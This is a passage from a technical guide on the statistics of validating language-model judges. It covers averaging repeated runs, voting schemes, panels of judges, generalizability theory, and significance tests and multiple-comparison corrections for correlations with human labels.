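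On SummEval, the weighting raised GPT-4's Spearman correlation with the experts, averaged over the four dimensions, from 0.502 to 0.514. Kendall's tau fell from 0.446 to 0.418, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the many ties among the unweighted whole-number scores, which can make tau misleadingly high. GPT-3.5's Spearman correlation rose more, from 0.346 to 0.401.

In *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, Chiang and Lee (2023) collected three ratings per story from an OpenAI model, by analogy with the three English teachers who rated the same stories. They averaged the model's ratings and the teachers' ratings before comparing them, and found Kendall correlations from 0.12 to 0.43. The analogy is loose because the three runs all come from one judge. For ratings of how relevant human-written stories were to their prompts, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.71 among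 the model's runs and 0.05 among the teachers.

Twenty runs then became a common choice. Chiang and Lee (2023) used 20 in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, and so did *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025). With G-Eval's prompt, Chiang and Lee found a much lower correlation at temperature 0.3 than at 1. This is probably because nearly all 20 runs return the same whole number at a low temperature, so their mean contains little more information than a single run.

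If the provider reveals token probabilities, one call is enough to calculate the judge's expected score. The GPT-4o judge in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) scores replies from 0 to 100 this way. In the paper's example, a probability of 60% for a score of 30 and 40% for a score of 40 gives 34. This matches the average over an unlimited number of runs, but only if the judge gives its score straight away. If it reasons first, the probabilities depend on that reasoning, which might differ in another run, so repeated runs are still needed.

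### How much averaging raises the correlation

Let r₁ be the correlation between one run's scores and the human scores, and q the correlation between two runs' scores. The correlation between the mean of k runs and the human scores follows in three steps. These are simpler if we rescale the human scores and each run's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

1. Each run now has a covariance of r₁ with the people's scores, so the mean of the runs does too.
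2. The variance of the mean is the sum of k variances of 1 and k(k − 1) covariances of q, divided by k². This simplifies to [1 + (k − 1)q] ÷ k. It is less than 1 unless the runs are identical, because the random parts of their scores partly cancel.
3. The correlation is the covariance divided by the standard deviation of the mean, which gives

correlation for k runs = r₁ × √{ k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)q] }

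This is the Spearman-Brown formula applied to the judge instead of the panel. It assumes that all runs have the same variance and the same correlation with human labels, and that every pair of runs is equally correlated. Runs with the same model, prompt and settings should meet these conditions, apart from chance differences. The table shows the result for a judge whose single runs have a correlation of 0.50 with human labels.

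| Runs averaged | q = 0.95 | q = 0.8 | q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.509 | 0.537 | 0.612 |
| 5 | 0.510 | 0.546 | 0.645 |
| 20 | 0.512 | 0.556 | 0.690 |
| No limit | 0.513 | 0.559 | 0.707 |

If the runs are nearly identical, repeating them is close to a waste of money. When q is 0.8, three runs give almost two-thirds of the possible gain, and the next 17 add only 0.019. When q is 0.5, averaging makes a large difference, so there is a good case for 10 or 20 runs.

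The last row is r₁ ÷ √q, the correction for attenuation with only the judge's reliability in the denominator. A developer can get close to this limit by averaging more runs of the judge. Correcting for noisy human labels, by contrast, estimates the correlation with a noise-free panel, which nobody has.

A developer can choose the number of runs by estimating q from two or three runs on the validation items. Getting within 5% of the limit takes three runs if q is 0.8 and ten if q is 0.5. Like r, q depends on the items as well as the judge. When Yagubyan's two judges scored single answers from 1 to 10, the reliability of one score was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. Range restriction probably lowered both figures, since the answers were almost equally good, averaging 9.3 and 9.4 in the two groups.

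The formula can also show that a noisy judge is better than it seems. In *Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran several judges of program code five times each, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. ICE-Score calls the model once per program, while CodeVisionary plans its own steps, uses tools and has several models discuss the program. The intraclass correlation between runs was 0.85 for ICE-Score and 0.52 for CodeVisionary. The average Spearman correlation between a single run and the reference scores was 0.40 for ICE-Score and 0.34 for CodeVisionary.

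If the intraclass correlations stand in for q, averaging five runs should give a correlation with the reference scores of about 0.43 for ICE-Score and 0.44 for CodeVisionary. ICE-Score, the simple judge, would lose its lead, but a developer would have to pay for five runs of a much more expensive method. CodeVisionary's correlation barely changed between runs, although its scores for individual programs varied. The noise in those scores lowers the correlation by a similar amount each time, so a stable correlation doesn't show that the scores themselves are stable.

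### Averaging scores or averaging correlations

The formula explains why the two meanings of "averaged over three runs" gave different figures for the invented table of six summaries. The three runs have correlations of 0.79, 0.57 and 0.89 with the average human scores, and the mean of these correlations is 0.75. Averaging the judge's scores across the runs first gives a correlation of 0.79. The formula predicts 0.80, which is slightly too high because the second run's scores are more spread out than those of the other two.

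The mean of the correlations estimates r₁, so it describes a judge that scores each item once. Developers who run their judge once on each of ten thousand replies should use this figure. The correlation of the averaged scores describes a judge whose users also average three runs. If developers validate a judge with 20 runs per item but then run it only once per item, they overstate its performance by a factor of 1.11 if q is 0.8 and 1.38 if q is 0.5.

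In the example "r = 0.55, p < 0.001, averaged over three runs", 0.55 could be the mean of three correlations or the correlation of the averaged scores, and the difference could be large. Suppose q is 0.5. If 0.55 is the mean of three correlations, the averaged scores would have a correlation of 0.67. If 0.55 is already the correlation of the averaged scores, a single run would have a correlation of only 0.45. Readers often can't even tell whether there was more than one run. In an audit of 628 papers, Anand found that fewer than one in four stated this.

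Choosing the best run is worse than either kind of average, and it can happen by accident. In Grayzel's first run on 200 proofs, the open model GPT-OSS-120B matched the human pass-or-fail verdict on 87.5%, the highest share of any judge. That run turned out to be the best of four, which averaged 85.1%.

### Mean, median and majority vote

The formula applies to the mean. The median, the middle score when the runs are sorted, is less sensitive to a single extreme score. If four runs return 4, 4, 4 and 5, and a program fails to read the fifth reply and records a 0, the mean is 3.4 and the median is 4.

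Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, studied such failures in panels of different judges. A program could not read 33% of the smallest judge's replies to multilingual prompts from one dataset. The average over all 13 judges was 3.4% on that dataset and 0.6% on another. *ROPOLL* replaces the mean with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the judges' sets of scores, which can withstand failures in just under half of the panel. The geometric median did far better than the mean when the researchers inserted extreme errors, but the mean did better under ordinary random noise.

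For repeated runs of one judge, it is simpler to treat an unreadable reply as missing and ask again, as Grayzel did for the fewer than 2% of calls that failed. The mean is then safe to use.

The median also discards information on a coarse scale. If a judge gives one summary a 4 in 60% of runs and another a 4 in 90%, with a 3 in all other runs, the second summary is probably better by the judge's criteria. With enough runs, the means approach 3.6 and 3.9, but both medians are 4. The mean is therefore usually better for computing a correlation or sorting items.

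A majority vote has the same drawback, because it treats a reply labelled harmful in six of ten runs the same as one labelled harmful in all ten. The share of runs that returned "harmful" is more useful for deciding which replies a person should read first. If a single verdict is necessary, a majority vote over an odd number of runs avoids ties between two labels.

Taking a majority vote over repeated runs makes the judge's more likely verdict win more often, whether or not it is correct. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time on half of the items and 40% of the time on the other half. A single run is right on 65% of items overall. A majority vote over three runs raises this to 66%, but a vote over 11 runs lowers it to 62%. With more runs it would approach 50%, because voting would remove nearly all the mistakes on the easy half and nearly all the correct answers on the hard half.

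Real judges seem to improve modestly when votes from a few runs are combined. Haldar and Hockenmaier had three open models decide whether summaries in the SummaC benchmark were consistent with their source articles. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha between the three runs, then percent balanced accuracy against human labels.

| Judge | Alpha between runs | Average single run | Majority of three | No sampling |
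|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59.1 | 61.4 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled version | 0.63 | 69.8 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 79.4 | 80.6 | 79.2 |

The majority vote of three runs had a higher balanced accuracy than the average single run for all three judges, by 1.2 to 2.5 points. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50, so Llama was 9.1 points above chance with one run and 11.4 with three, a relative increase of 25%. The increase was 13% for DeepSeek and 4% for Qwen. Llama, the least consistent judge, gained the most in relative terms, as the formula for averages would suggest, but was still by far the worst of the three.

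Haldar and Hockenmaier also conclude that turning off sampling, so that the judge always returns the same verdict, makes it less accurate. The evidence for this is weak, because the unsampled verdicts were only 0.2 to 0.7 points below the average single run, which is no more than the typical variation between runs. Sampling has the clearer advantage of making voting possible.

### How many votes a verdict needs

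Yagubyan used 29 questions in ten categories, each with two answers from different OpenAI models, and asked both judges to compare each pair 50 times. The flip rate of a question is the share of trials that did not return the most common verdict. It averaged 13.6% but varied widely between questions. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict in every trial on 8 questions and GPT-4.1-mini did so on 10, while each judge had a flip rate above 20% on 8 questions. The highest flip rate was 56%, which can exceed 50% because the judges could also declare a tie.

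The flip rate understates how often two runs disagree. With two possible verdicts and a flip rate of f, two runs disagree with probability 2f(1 − f), which is 32% when the flip rate is 20%.

Yagubyan then drew smaller numbers of trials at random and checked how often their majority matched the majority of all 50. One trial matched 86.6% of the time. About three trials were enough for 90%, and 11 for 95%. These averages combine two very different groups of questions. On the 14 steadiest questions, three trials gave 95%. On the other 15, it took 15 trials to reach 90%, and even 50 were not enough for 95%.

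Fifty votes on a question of the second kind may be a poor use of money. If 28 votes favour one answer and 22 the other, it is usually sensible to conclude that the judge has no clear preference. Yagubyan suggests starting with 5 to 10 trials and adding more only for close comparisons. The answers in this study were deliberately similar in quality, so judges would probably need fewer votes on a more varied set. The 95% figure describes agreement with the judge's own long-run verdict, which people may not share.

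Some of the flips may come from the order of the answers rather than from sampling. Yagubyan randomised the order of the two answers between trials, so even a deterministic judge that always chose the first answer would split its verdicts about evenly. If the order also varied in the test at temperature 0, this could explain why one question still had a flip rate of 50%.

The size of the position bias is unclear. Yagubyan reports that the first answer won the majority on 21 of 29 questions with GPT-4o-mini, but elsewhere suggests that the figure may partly reflect the model's preference for answers from its own family. An analyst can separate position bias from noise by repeating each order several times. Changes within one order are noise, and a consistent difference between the orders is position bias. Showing each order equally often balances the bias in the final vote.

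### What more runs cannot fix

Averaging reduces only the errors that vary from run to run. If a judge scores every reply a point too high, the mean of 20 runs is also a point too high. Averaging doesn't correct a preference for long answers or a misunderstanding of the instructions either.

The wording of the prompt can affect agreement with human labels more than averaging additional runs does. Chiang and Lee averaged 20 ratings from ChatGPT for each SummEval summary. The correlation with the experts' coherence ratings was 0.344 when the prompt asked for only a number, and 0.635 when it asked ChatGPT to analyse the summary first.

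Prompts with the same meaning can give different results. Yagubyan compared two such prompts on ten questions with both judges, using 20 trials each, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 question-judge pairs. Chance probably explains only a small part of this, since the majority of 20 votes matched the 50-trial verdict about 97% of the time in the main experiment. The choice of model mattered about as much, since the two judges preferred the same answer on 22 of the 29 questions.

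Generalizability theory, which researchers in educational measurement developed for tests with several sources of error, puts these sources into one calculation. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, explains it with simulated ratings of 120 written requests by learners of English. Three models rate each request with four versions of the same instructions, five times each. The analysis divides the variance of the ratings into parts. These are the ones that affect the order of the requests:

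| Source of variance | Size | What reduces its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting differences between requests | 1.089 | Nothing, since this is the signal |
| Prompts order the requests differently | 0.052 | More prompts |
| Models order the requests differently | 0.154 | More models |
| Prompt-and-model combinations order them differently | 0.072 | More prompts or models |
| Differences between runs, and other leftover noise | 0.108 | More prompts, models or runs |

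The generalizability coefficient is the signal divided by the sum of the signal and the remaining error. It estimates how stable the order would be across other acceptable prompts and models. For one prompt, one model and one run, it is 1.089 ÷ (1.089 + 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072 + 0.108) = 0.74. Five runs reduce the last term from 0.108 to 0.022 and raise the coefficient to 0.78. Unlimited runs would raise it only to 0.80.

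Running each of two prompts once on each of two models halves the second and third terms in the sum and divides the last two by four. This gives a coefficient of 0.88 with four calls per request instead of five. Four prompts with one model would give 0.84. The usual check between runs gives an alpha of about 0.93 even for a single prompt and model, because it counts effects specific to that prompt and model as signal.

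If a developer will only ever use these models, the scores are meant to measure the models' shared judgment, so differences between the models no longer count as error. For four prompts and three models, run once each, this raises the coefficient from 0.93 to 0.98, but the higher figure applies only to these models.

Kishore chose the variances in advance, so the example shows how to do the calculation but not how large the terms are for real judges. Kishore also built in a bias towards long requests. The averaged ratings correlated 0.88 with the average of three simulated human raters and passed the usual agreement checks, yet the judges gave an extra 0.23 points for each standard deviation of length. The bias appeared only when length was compared directly with the difference between judge and human scores.

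Real data show a similar limit when judges are used to rank systems. Anand collected about 350,000 judgments and calculated how reliable a ranking from a single judge could become. On MT-Bench questions, with answers scored from 0 to 5, the reliability coefficient could not exceed 0.60 for a judge from a group of nine, or 0.80 for one from the six current models in that group. More questions and more runs can't raise this limit, because judges differ in which systems they favour. Asking judges to compare pairs of answers raised the limit to 0.99, though systems then won 8.6 percentage points more often when their answer came first.

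### Panels of different judges

Using several models is the obvious remedy for the peculiarities of one, but models also make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 items from MNLI, the dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. The correct label for each item was the most common choice of 100 people. Kohli marked each judge right or wrong on every item and computed the correlation between the errors of each pair of judges. The average, φ, was 0.391. The effective number of independent votes is

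k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)φ] = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

This has the same form as the expression under the square root in the averaging formula, but φ measures only shared mistakes, while q also includes agreement on correct scores. With φ at 0.391, an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only about 2.6 votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Two related datasets gave similar results, with 2.35 and 2.48 effective votes.

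The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the MNLI items, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On the other two datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the panel, since Kohli identified the best judge from the same labels used to score it. The best judge also changed, from Qwen3-32B on MNLI to Claude Sonnet 4.5 on one of the other datasets. Without human labels, a developer would not know which judge to choose, and using a panel at least avoids the risk of choosing the worst.

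Grayzel reports a similar result for three cheap judges of mathematical proofs. On 1,000 proofs, the majority vote matched the human verdict 86.3% of the time, and the best single judge matched it 87.3% of the time. A different judge had been best on the earlier sample of 200. Passing a proof only if all three judges passed it gave 87.9% agreement, which was too close to the others to count as a clear improvement. Compared with the majority vote, this rule raised precision from 0.744 to 0.855 but lowered recall from 0.912 to 0.777, so it makes sense when passing a wrong proof is worse than rejecting a correct one.

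Panels are more clearly useful for cancelling differences in strictness. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, had five models judge each other's answers to MT-Bench questions, and three different models came first depending on the judge. They then assigned the judges in rotation, so that each scored an equal share of the answers instead of all of them. With five judge calls per question, a single judge and the full panel ranked different models first in 51% of simulated evaluations. This fell to 20% with rotation and 27% when all five judges scored the same answer. Zhu and colleagues measured success against the panel's average, which still contains any bias the five judges share.

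## Significance tests for one correlation and for the difference between two

Averaging runs does not remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of items. Readers need to know how large that uncertainty is to interpret r, or a difference in r between two judges.

### Testing r against zero

The p-value that software prints beside a correlation nearly always comes from a t-test against a true correlation of zero. For n items,

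t = r × √(n − 2) ÷ √(1 − r²)

The software compares t with Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve whose tails are thicker in small samples. In the earlier example, people scored five items 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the judge scored them 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5. This gives r = 0.945, so t = 0.945 × √3 ÷ √0.107 = 5.0 and p = 0.015. The result is significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.38 to 0.996, so the judge could be nearly perfect or rather poor.

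An r of 0.073 is about the highest correlation the Qwen judge reached with SummEval's crowdworkers. With 1,600 items, that r gives a t of 2.93 and a p-value of about 0.003 if the items are independent, about a fifth of the p-value for the five items. But r² is only 0.005, so the judge's scores account for about 0.5% of the variance in people's scores. The judge would put about 52% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing.

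Rejecting the hypothesis of zero correlation shows that some association exists, which is a very low standard for a judge. If people slightly prefer longer summaries, a program that only counted words would meet that standard in a large enough sample. As Wei notes, the WMT translation competition does not use this test to evaluate its metrics.

| Independent items | Smallest r with p below 0.05 | 95% interval around an r of 0.55 |
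|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.88 | −0.65 to 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.63 | −0.12 to 0.88 |
| 40 | 0.31 | 0.29 to 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.40 to 0.67 |
| 1,600 | 0.05 | 0.51 to 0.58 |

The example result "r = 0.55, p < 0.001" can come from as few as 33 independent items. With that many items, the confidence interval for the correlation would run from 0.25 to 0.75, so the p-value gives little information about how good the judge is.

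### Fisher's transformation, the bootstrap and permutation

The intervals in the table come from a method that the statistician Ronald Fisher devised. Because r cannot exceed 1, a high r has more room to err downwards than upwards. Fisher's transformation stretches the scale to remove this asymmetry:

z = ½ × ln[(1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)]

The standard error of z, its typical sampling error, is 1 ÷ √(n − 3). To get a 95% confidence interval, an analyst adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors from z, then converts both ends back to correlations. For the five items, z is 1.782 and the standard error is 0.707, so the interval for z runs from 0.396 to 3.168, and the interval for the correlation runs from 0.38 to 0.996.

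The method assumes that the items are independent and that the two sets of scores follow a joint normal distribution. Ratings from 1 to 5 can only approximate a normal distribution. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, found that neither the human nor the automatic scores in their three datasets were generally normal. The paper also gives versions of the method for rank correlations, with a standard error of √(1 + r²/2) ÷ √(n − 3) for Spearman's rho and √0.437 ÷ √(n − 4) for Kendall's tau.

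A 95% bootstrap interval for a correlation contains the middle 95% of the correlations computed from several thousand samples drawn with replacement from the original items. It does not require normally distributed scores. Dev and colleagues computed bootstrap intervals for their judges' errors, and Tiwari drew 5,000 samples from 300 responses. The method assumes that the original sample represents the items the judge will evaluate and that the units drawn are independent. A small sample may lack some kinds of items, which resampling cannot add.

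A permutation test gets its p-value by counting shuffles of the judge's scores, as in the earlier example with six summaries. The five items have 120 possible shuffles. Eight of them give a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.945, because the judge has two pairs of tied scores. The p-value is 8 ÷ 120 = 0.067, so the result is no longer significant. The t-test's p-value of 0.015 relied on assuming normality, which five ratings can't justify.

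Permutation tests assume that every shuffle is equally likely under the null hypothesis, a property called exchangeability. They give a p-value but no confidence interval, so they don't replace the other two methods.

### Items that share a source

Exchangeability fails when some items belong together. The 720 shuffles of the six invented summaries moved scores between the two articles, even though the people and the judge had both scored one article's summaries higher. If the analyst shuffles scores only among summaries of the same article, all 36 shuffles give a correlation at least as high as the observed 0.79. The observed correlation is therefore no evidence that the judge can tell a better summary of an article from a worse one.

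SummEval has the same structure, with 16 summaries of each of 100 articles. If an article is confusing, people and the judge may both give all 16 of its summaries low scores. A formula that assumes 1,600 independent cases counts this one coincidence as 16 pieces of evidence.

For a test against zero, the equivalent number of independent items is roughly

n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × h × j]

where m is the number of items per cluster, h is the correlation between people's scores for two items in the same cluster, and j is the same correlation for the judge's scores. If h and j are both 0.4, SummEval's 1,600 summaries are worth 1,600 ÷ (1 + 15 × 0.16), or about 470 independent ones. An r of 0.073 would then have a p-value of about 0.11 instead of 0.003. The number would fall to 100 only if every article's summaries all got the same score.

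The summaries also cluster by system, since each system wrote 100 of them. With clusters this large, a weaker resemblance between summaries can reduce the effective sample size more. If h and j were both 0.25 for summaries by the same system, that alone would reduce it from 1,600 to about 220. Repeated runs of the judge on one item also form a cluster, so counting them as extra items overstates the sample size too.

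The remedy is to draw whole clusters in the bootstrap, so that drawing an article brings in all of its summaries. Rao and Callison-Burch prefer the bootstrap to formulas for agreement statistics, but warn that drawing single decisions understates the uncertainty. Their main example is a rubric with several criteria per item, where one misreading by the judge can cause several wrong verdicts. They recommend drawing items and then, optionally, criteria within each item. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), a study of language models that judge recorded conversations, likewise drew whole sessions, each with its scores on all eight dimensions.

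### When there are too few units to resample

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, strongly advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items. This is compatible with Rao and Callison-Burch's recommendation, which concerns which units to draw rather than how many are needed.

Arawjo used simulations to test many interval methods on yes-or-no labels, ratings from 1 to 5 and continuous scores, in samples of 15 to 100 items. Bootstrap intervals were too narrow in almost every case. One demonstration compared eight prompts on 20 items drawn from a larger set in which the true differences were known. The ordinary 95% bootstrap interval contained the true difference only 88% of the time, and a version meant to improve on it did so 82% of the time. For paired yes-or-no labels, no version of the bootstrap contained the true difference 95% of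 the time, even with 100 items.

The simulations covered only averages and differences between averages, so 100 items is only a rough guide for correlations. There is little reason to expect correlations to need fewer items, since one unusual item can change r a lot. If the items are clustered, the analyst should count the clusters, not the items. SummEval's 100 articles are just enough for a clustered bootstrap, but 1,600 summaries of 20 articles would not be enough.

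With fewer than 100 independent items, Fisher's interval is a reasonable choice if the scores are roughly normal, and a permutation test can check the p-value. With fewer than 100 clusters, there is no equally simple substitute. A clustered bootstrap is still better than one that ignores the clusters, but its interval is probably too narrow, so a result close to the threshold should count as undecided.

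*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared agreement among language models with agreement among human examiners in grading Thai bar exam essays. Krippendorff's alpha was higher among the models, and the 95% interval for the difference, from 5,000 bootstrap samples of only 15 graded cells, ran from 0.03 to 0.76. The study calls the direction of the difference robust, but a slightly wider interval would include zero. Three contested cells also account for most of the gap. Without them, alpha was 0.79 for the models and 0.73 for the examiners.

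### Two judges on the same items

Suppose judge A has a correlation of 0.60 with human labels and judge B has 0.50, both on the same 100 items. Their 95% intervals are 0.46 to 0.71 and 0.34 to 0.63. Because these intervals overlap heavily, many readers would conclude that the judges do not differ significantly.

Two correlations can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap. Much of the uncertainty in each interval comes from the choice of items, which the two judges share. If the sample happened to contain many easy items, both correlations would be too high, but the gap between them would change little. So the gap can be much more certain than either correlation. Relying on overlap mostly leads to missing real differences, because intervals that don't overlap usually do indicate one.

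Williams' test takes the shared items into account. Wei recommends it for comparing metrics, and Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel (2024), in *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?*, used it to compare language-model judges with older metrics. Let a and b be the two judges' correlations with people, and c the correlation between the judges. Then

t = (a − b) × √[(n − 1)(1 + c)] ÷ √[ 2K(n − 1) ÷ (n − 3) + (1 − c)³ × (a + b)² ÷ 4 ]

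where K = 1 − a² − b² − c² + 2abc, and t has n − 3 degrees of freedom.

If the judges have a correlation of 0.80 with each other, K = 1 − 0.36 − 0.25 − 0.64 + 0.48 = 0.23. The numerator is 0.1 × √(99 × 1.8) = 1.335 and the denominator is √(0.469 + 0.002) = 0.687, so t is 1.94 and p is 0.055.

| Correlation between the two judges | t | p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.09 | 0.28 |
| 0.8 | 1.94 | 0.055 |
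| 0.9 | 2.77 | 0.007 |

The two separate intervals are the same in every row. The rows differ in how strongly the judges' scores correlate with each other, which reports often omit. In Gupta and colleagues' check of their safety tool, Claude Opus 4.1 had a correlation of 0.86 with the human labels on 40 transcripts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.75. By Williams' test, p would be about 0.08 if the two models' scores had a correlation of 0.7 with each other, and about 0.04 if it were 0.8. These values are approximate because the figures are Spearman correlations and the test is meant for Pearson's r. Publishing the scores for each transcript would let readers test the difference themselves.

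Williams' test assumes normal scores and independent items. A paired bootstrap doesn't assume normality, and if it resamples whole clusters, it doesn't need independent items either. For each new sample, the analyst computes both judges' correlations on the same items and records the difference, then reports the middle 95% of those differences as the interval. A permutation test puts both judges' scores on a common scale, repeatedly swaps them on randomly selected items, and counts how often the difference in correlation is at least as large as the observed one. Tests that compare two systems work similarly. In *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024), for example, each random split contains exactly one translation of every sentence.

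The voice-agent study compared the judge's correlation with people to the correlation between people, and treated the two as equal on the seven of eight dimensions where their intervals overlapped. Overlap was a poor test for the handling of accents and dialects, where the intervals were −0.12 to 0.17 for the judge and −0.01 to 0.29 for people. Both intervals include zero, so they could overlap even if neither the judge nor the people were measuring anything.

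Overlapping intervals can also hide a clear difference between systems. In *Autorubric* (2026), which presents a framework for grading with rubrics, the bootstrap intervals of the two best research assistants overlapped. A paired permutation test on the 65 questions gave p = 0.003 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and p = 0.219 with Gemini 3 Flash. *Autorubric* concludes that the ranking of the two systems depends on the judge, but a significant result with one judge and a non-significant result with the other don't prove that the judges differ. Both judges scored the same system higher, by 0.073 with Claude and 0.039 with Gemini, and showing that the judges differ would require a test of the difference between those two gaps.

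### How few differences survived in 2021

Deutsch and colleagues tested which of these methods work on real summarisation data, using automatic metrics older than today's prompted judges. Their three datasets, including SummEval, each had 16 to 58 systems and 48 to 100 inputs. Their bootstrap could redraw the inputs, the systems or both. Redrawing only the inputs treats the systems as fixed, so the resulting confidence interval applies only to those systems.

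To test the intervals, they split the systems and inputs in half at random, computed a 95% interval on one half, and checked whether it contained the correlation on the other half. They repeated this 1,000 times for one metric. The table shows the share of trials on SummEval in which the interval contained that correlation.

| Method | Correlation of system averages | Average correlation within each article |
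|---|---|---|
| Fisher's transformation | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Redraw systems only | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Redraw inputs only | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Redraw both | 0.98 | 0.93 |

Deutsch and colleagues recommend redrawing both, since this came closest to 95%. But the correlation on the second half also contains sampling noise. If the two halves were equally noisy and independent, a perfectly accurate 95% interval for the true correlation would contain the second half's correlation only about 83% of the time. Compared with 83%, redrawing both gives intervals that are somewhat too wide, and Fisher's 0.87 for system averages is good. Redrawing only the inputs still looks too narrow. Fisher's 1.00 in the last column means the intervals were far too wide to be useful.

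They also measured power, the probability that a test detects a real difference. They needed one metric that was certainly worse than another, so they compared ROUGE-1, which counts words shared with a reference summary, with a version that used only a random share of each summary's words. A permutation test that swapped scores on individual summaries had the most power. For system averages, Williams' test and the paired bootstrap almost never detected the difference.

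Deutsch and colleagues think that Williams' test failed because the correlations were fairly low, around 0.6. In one set of translation metrics with correlations averaging 0.9, 81 of 231 pairs differed significantly under the test. When they shifted the correlations down to an average of 0.6, only 3 pairs did. Earlier results of "no significant difference" may therefore partly reflect a weak test. WMT counts a metric as a winner if no other metric significantly beats it, and in 2017 nine metrics shared first place for Chinese-to-English translation.

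With the stronger permutation test, two newer metrics, BERTScore and QAEval, were better than ROUGE in some settings, and no other metric was consistently better. The intervals were also wide. For one version of ROUGE on SummEval, the interval for Kendall's tau over system averages ran from −0.09 to 0.84, so that version could be ordering anywhere from 9% to 54% of system pairs wrongly.

Larger datasets have since given clearer results. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, applied one of the same permutation tests to six translation datasets, each with more than 1,000 inputs and 25 to 35 metrics. Depending on the dataset, 65% to 88% of pairs of metrics differed significantly at 0.05 in Pearson's r over system averages. On one dataset, 355 of 465 pairs did, compared with about 23 expected by chance if no metrics differed. With Kendall's tau, the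 share was 42% to 73%.

These figures don't directly contradict the 2021 ones. Gao and colleagues swapped the metrics' scores on an input for all systems at once, so their conclusions apply to the 11 to 17 systems in each dataset and might not hold for new systems. They also used at least ten times as many inputs as SummEval, and their comparisons included very weak metrics alongside strong ones.

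Chhun and colleagues' results are closer to what a developer usually faces when choosing a judge. On 1,056 short stories, the open model Beluga-13B had an average Kendall correlation of 0.25 with human ratings, compared with at most 0.18 for the older metrics. Many of those differences had p-values below 0.01. For the difference between Beluga and ChatGPT, which also averaged 0.18, the p-values ranged from 0.01 to 0.14 across the six criteria. When scores were averaged for each system, Beluga's lead over the best older metric was larger, at 0.70 against 0.57, but every p-value was above 0.11 because there were so few systems. The p-values for single stories are probably too small, since several systems wrote a story for each prompt and Williams' test treats all the stories as independent.

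### Tables full of stars

Validation papers often print a large table of correlations with a star beside each significant one. Five judges, four dimensions and three datasets make 60 correlations. If all the true values were zero and the tests were independent, about three would get a star, and the chance of at least one would be 95%. Comparing the judges with each other makes the problem worse, because five judges form ten pairs, which adds 120 comparisons across the same dimensions and datasets.

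The simplest correction for running several tests is Bonferroni's, which multiplies every p-value by the number of tests. Holm's method also keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, and it is never less powerful. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With six tests, it multiplies the smallest by six, the next by five and so on, and stops at the first result above 0.05. That result and all later ones are treated as not significant.

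The Benjamini-Hochberg method gives a weaker guarantee, that on average at most 5% of the results it declares significant will be false. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then multiplies each by the number of tests and divides by its position in the list. It finds the last result whose adjusted value is at or below 0.05 and declares that result and all earlier ones significant. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or have common kinds of positive dependence.

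| Original p | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| 0.009 | 0.054 | 0.045 | 0.027 |
| 0.018 | 0.108 | 0.072 | 0.036 |
| 0.030 | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.045 |
| 0.045 | 0.270 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.210 | 1 | 0.210 | 0.210 |

Five of these six invented results would get a star without correction. Bonferroni keeps one, Holm two and Benjamini-Hochberg four. Holm suits a few planned comparisons where a single false claim would be harmful, such as a claim that a new judge should replace an old one. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a large exploratory table, and Chhun and colleagues used it for this reason. Arawjo adds that simple corrections are stricter than necessary when many comparisons share the same items. The Romano-Wolf method accounts for this by resampling, though Arawjo recommends it only with 30 items or more.

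*Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) is a careful recent example. Han and Kim had a model rewrite the parts of a scoring rubric on which five judges disagreed most, then checked whether the judges agreed more with each other and with people. They fixed nine comparisons in advance, three for each of three datasets, used a paired clustered bootstrap and applied Holm's method to the p-values.

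On SummEval, Krippendorff's alpha between the judges rose by 0.069, with an interval from 0.046 to 0.092 and a corrected p-value below 0.001. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, agreement with physicians fell by 0.023 on a measure that averages the F1 scores of the two verdicts. The interval for this change, −0.043 to −0.003, excludes zero, so a reader who looked only at the interval would have reported a significant decline. The corrected p-value, however, was 0.155. The two results differ because Han and Kim corrected the p-values but not the intervals. The uncorrected p-value must have been about 0.026.

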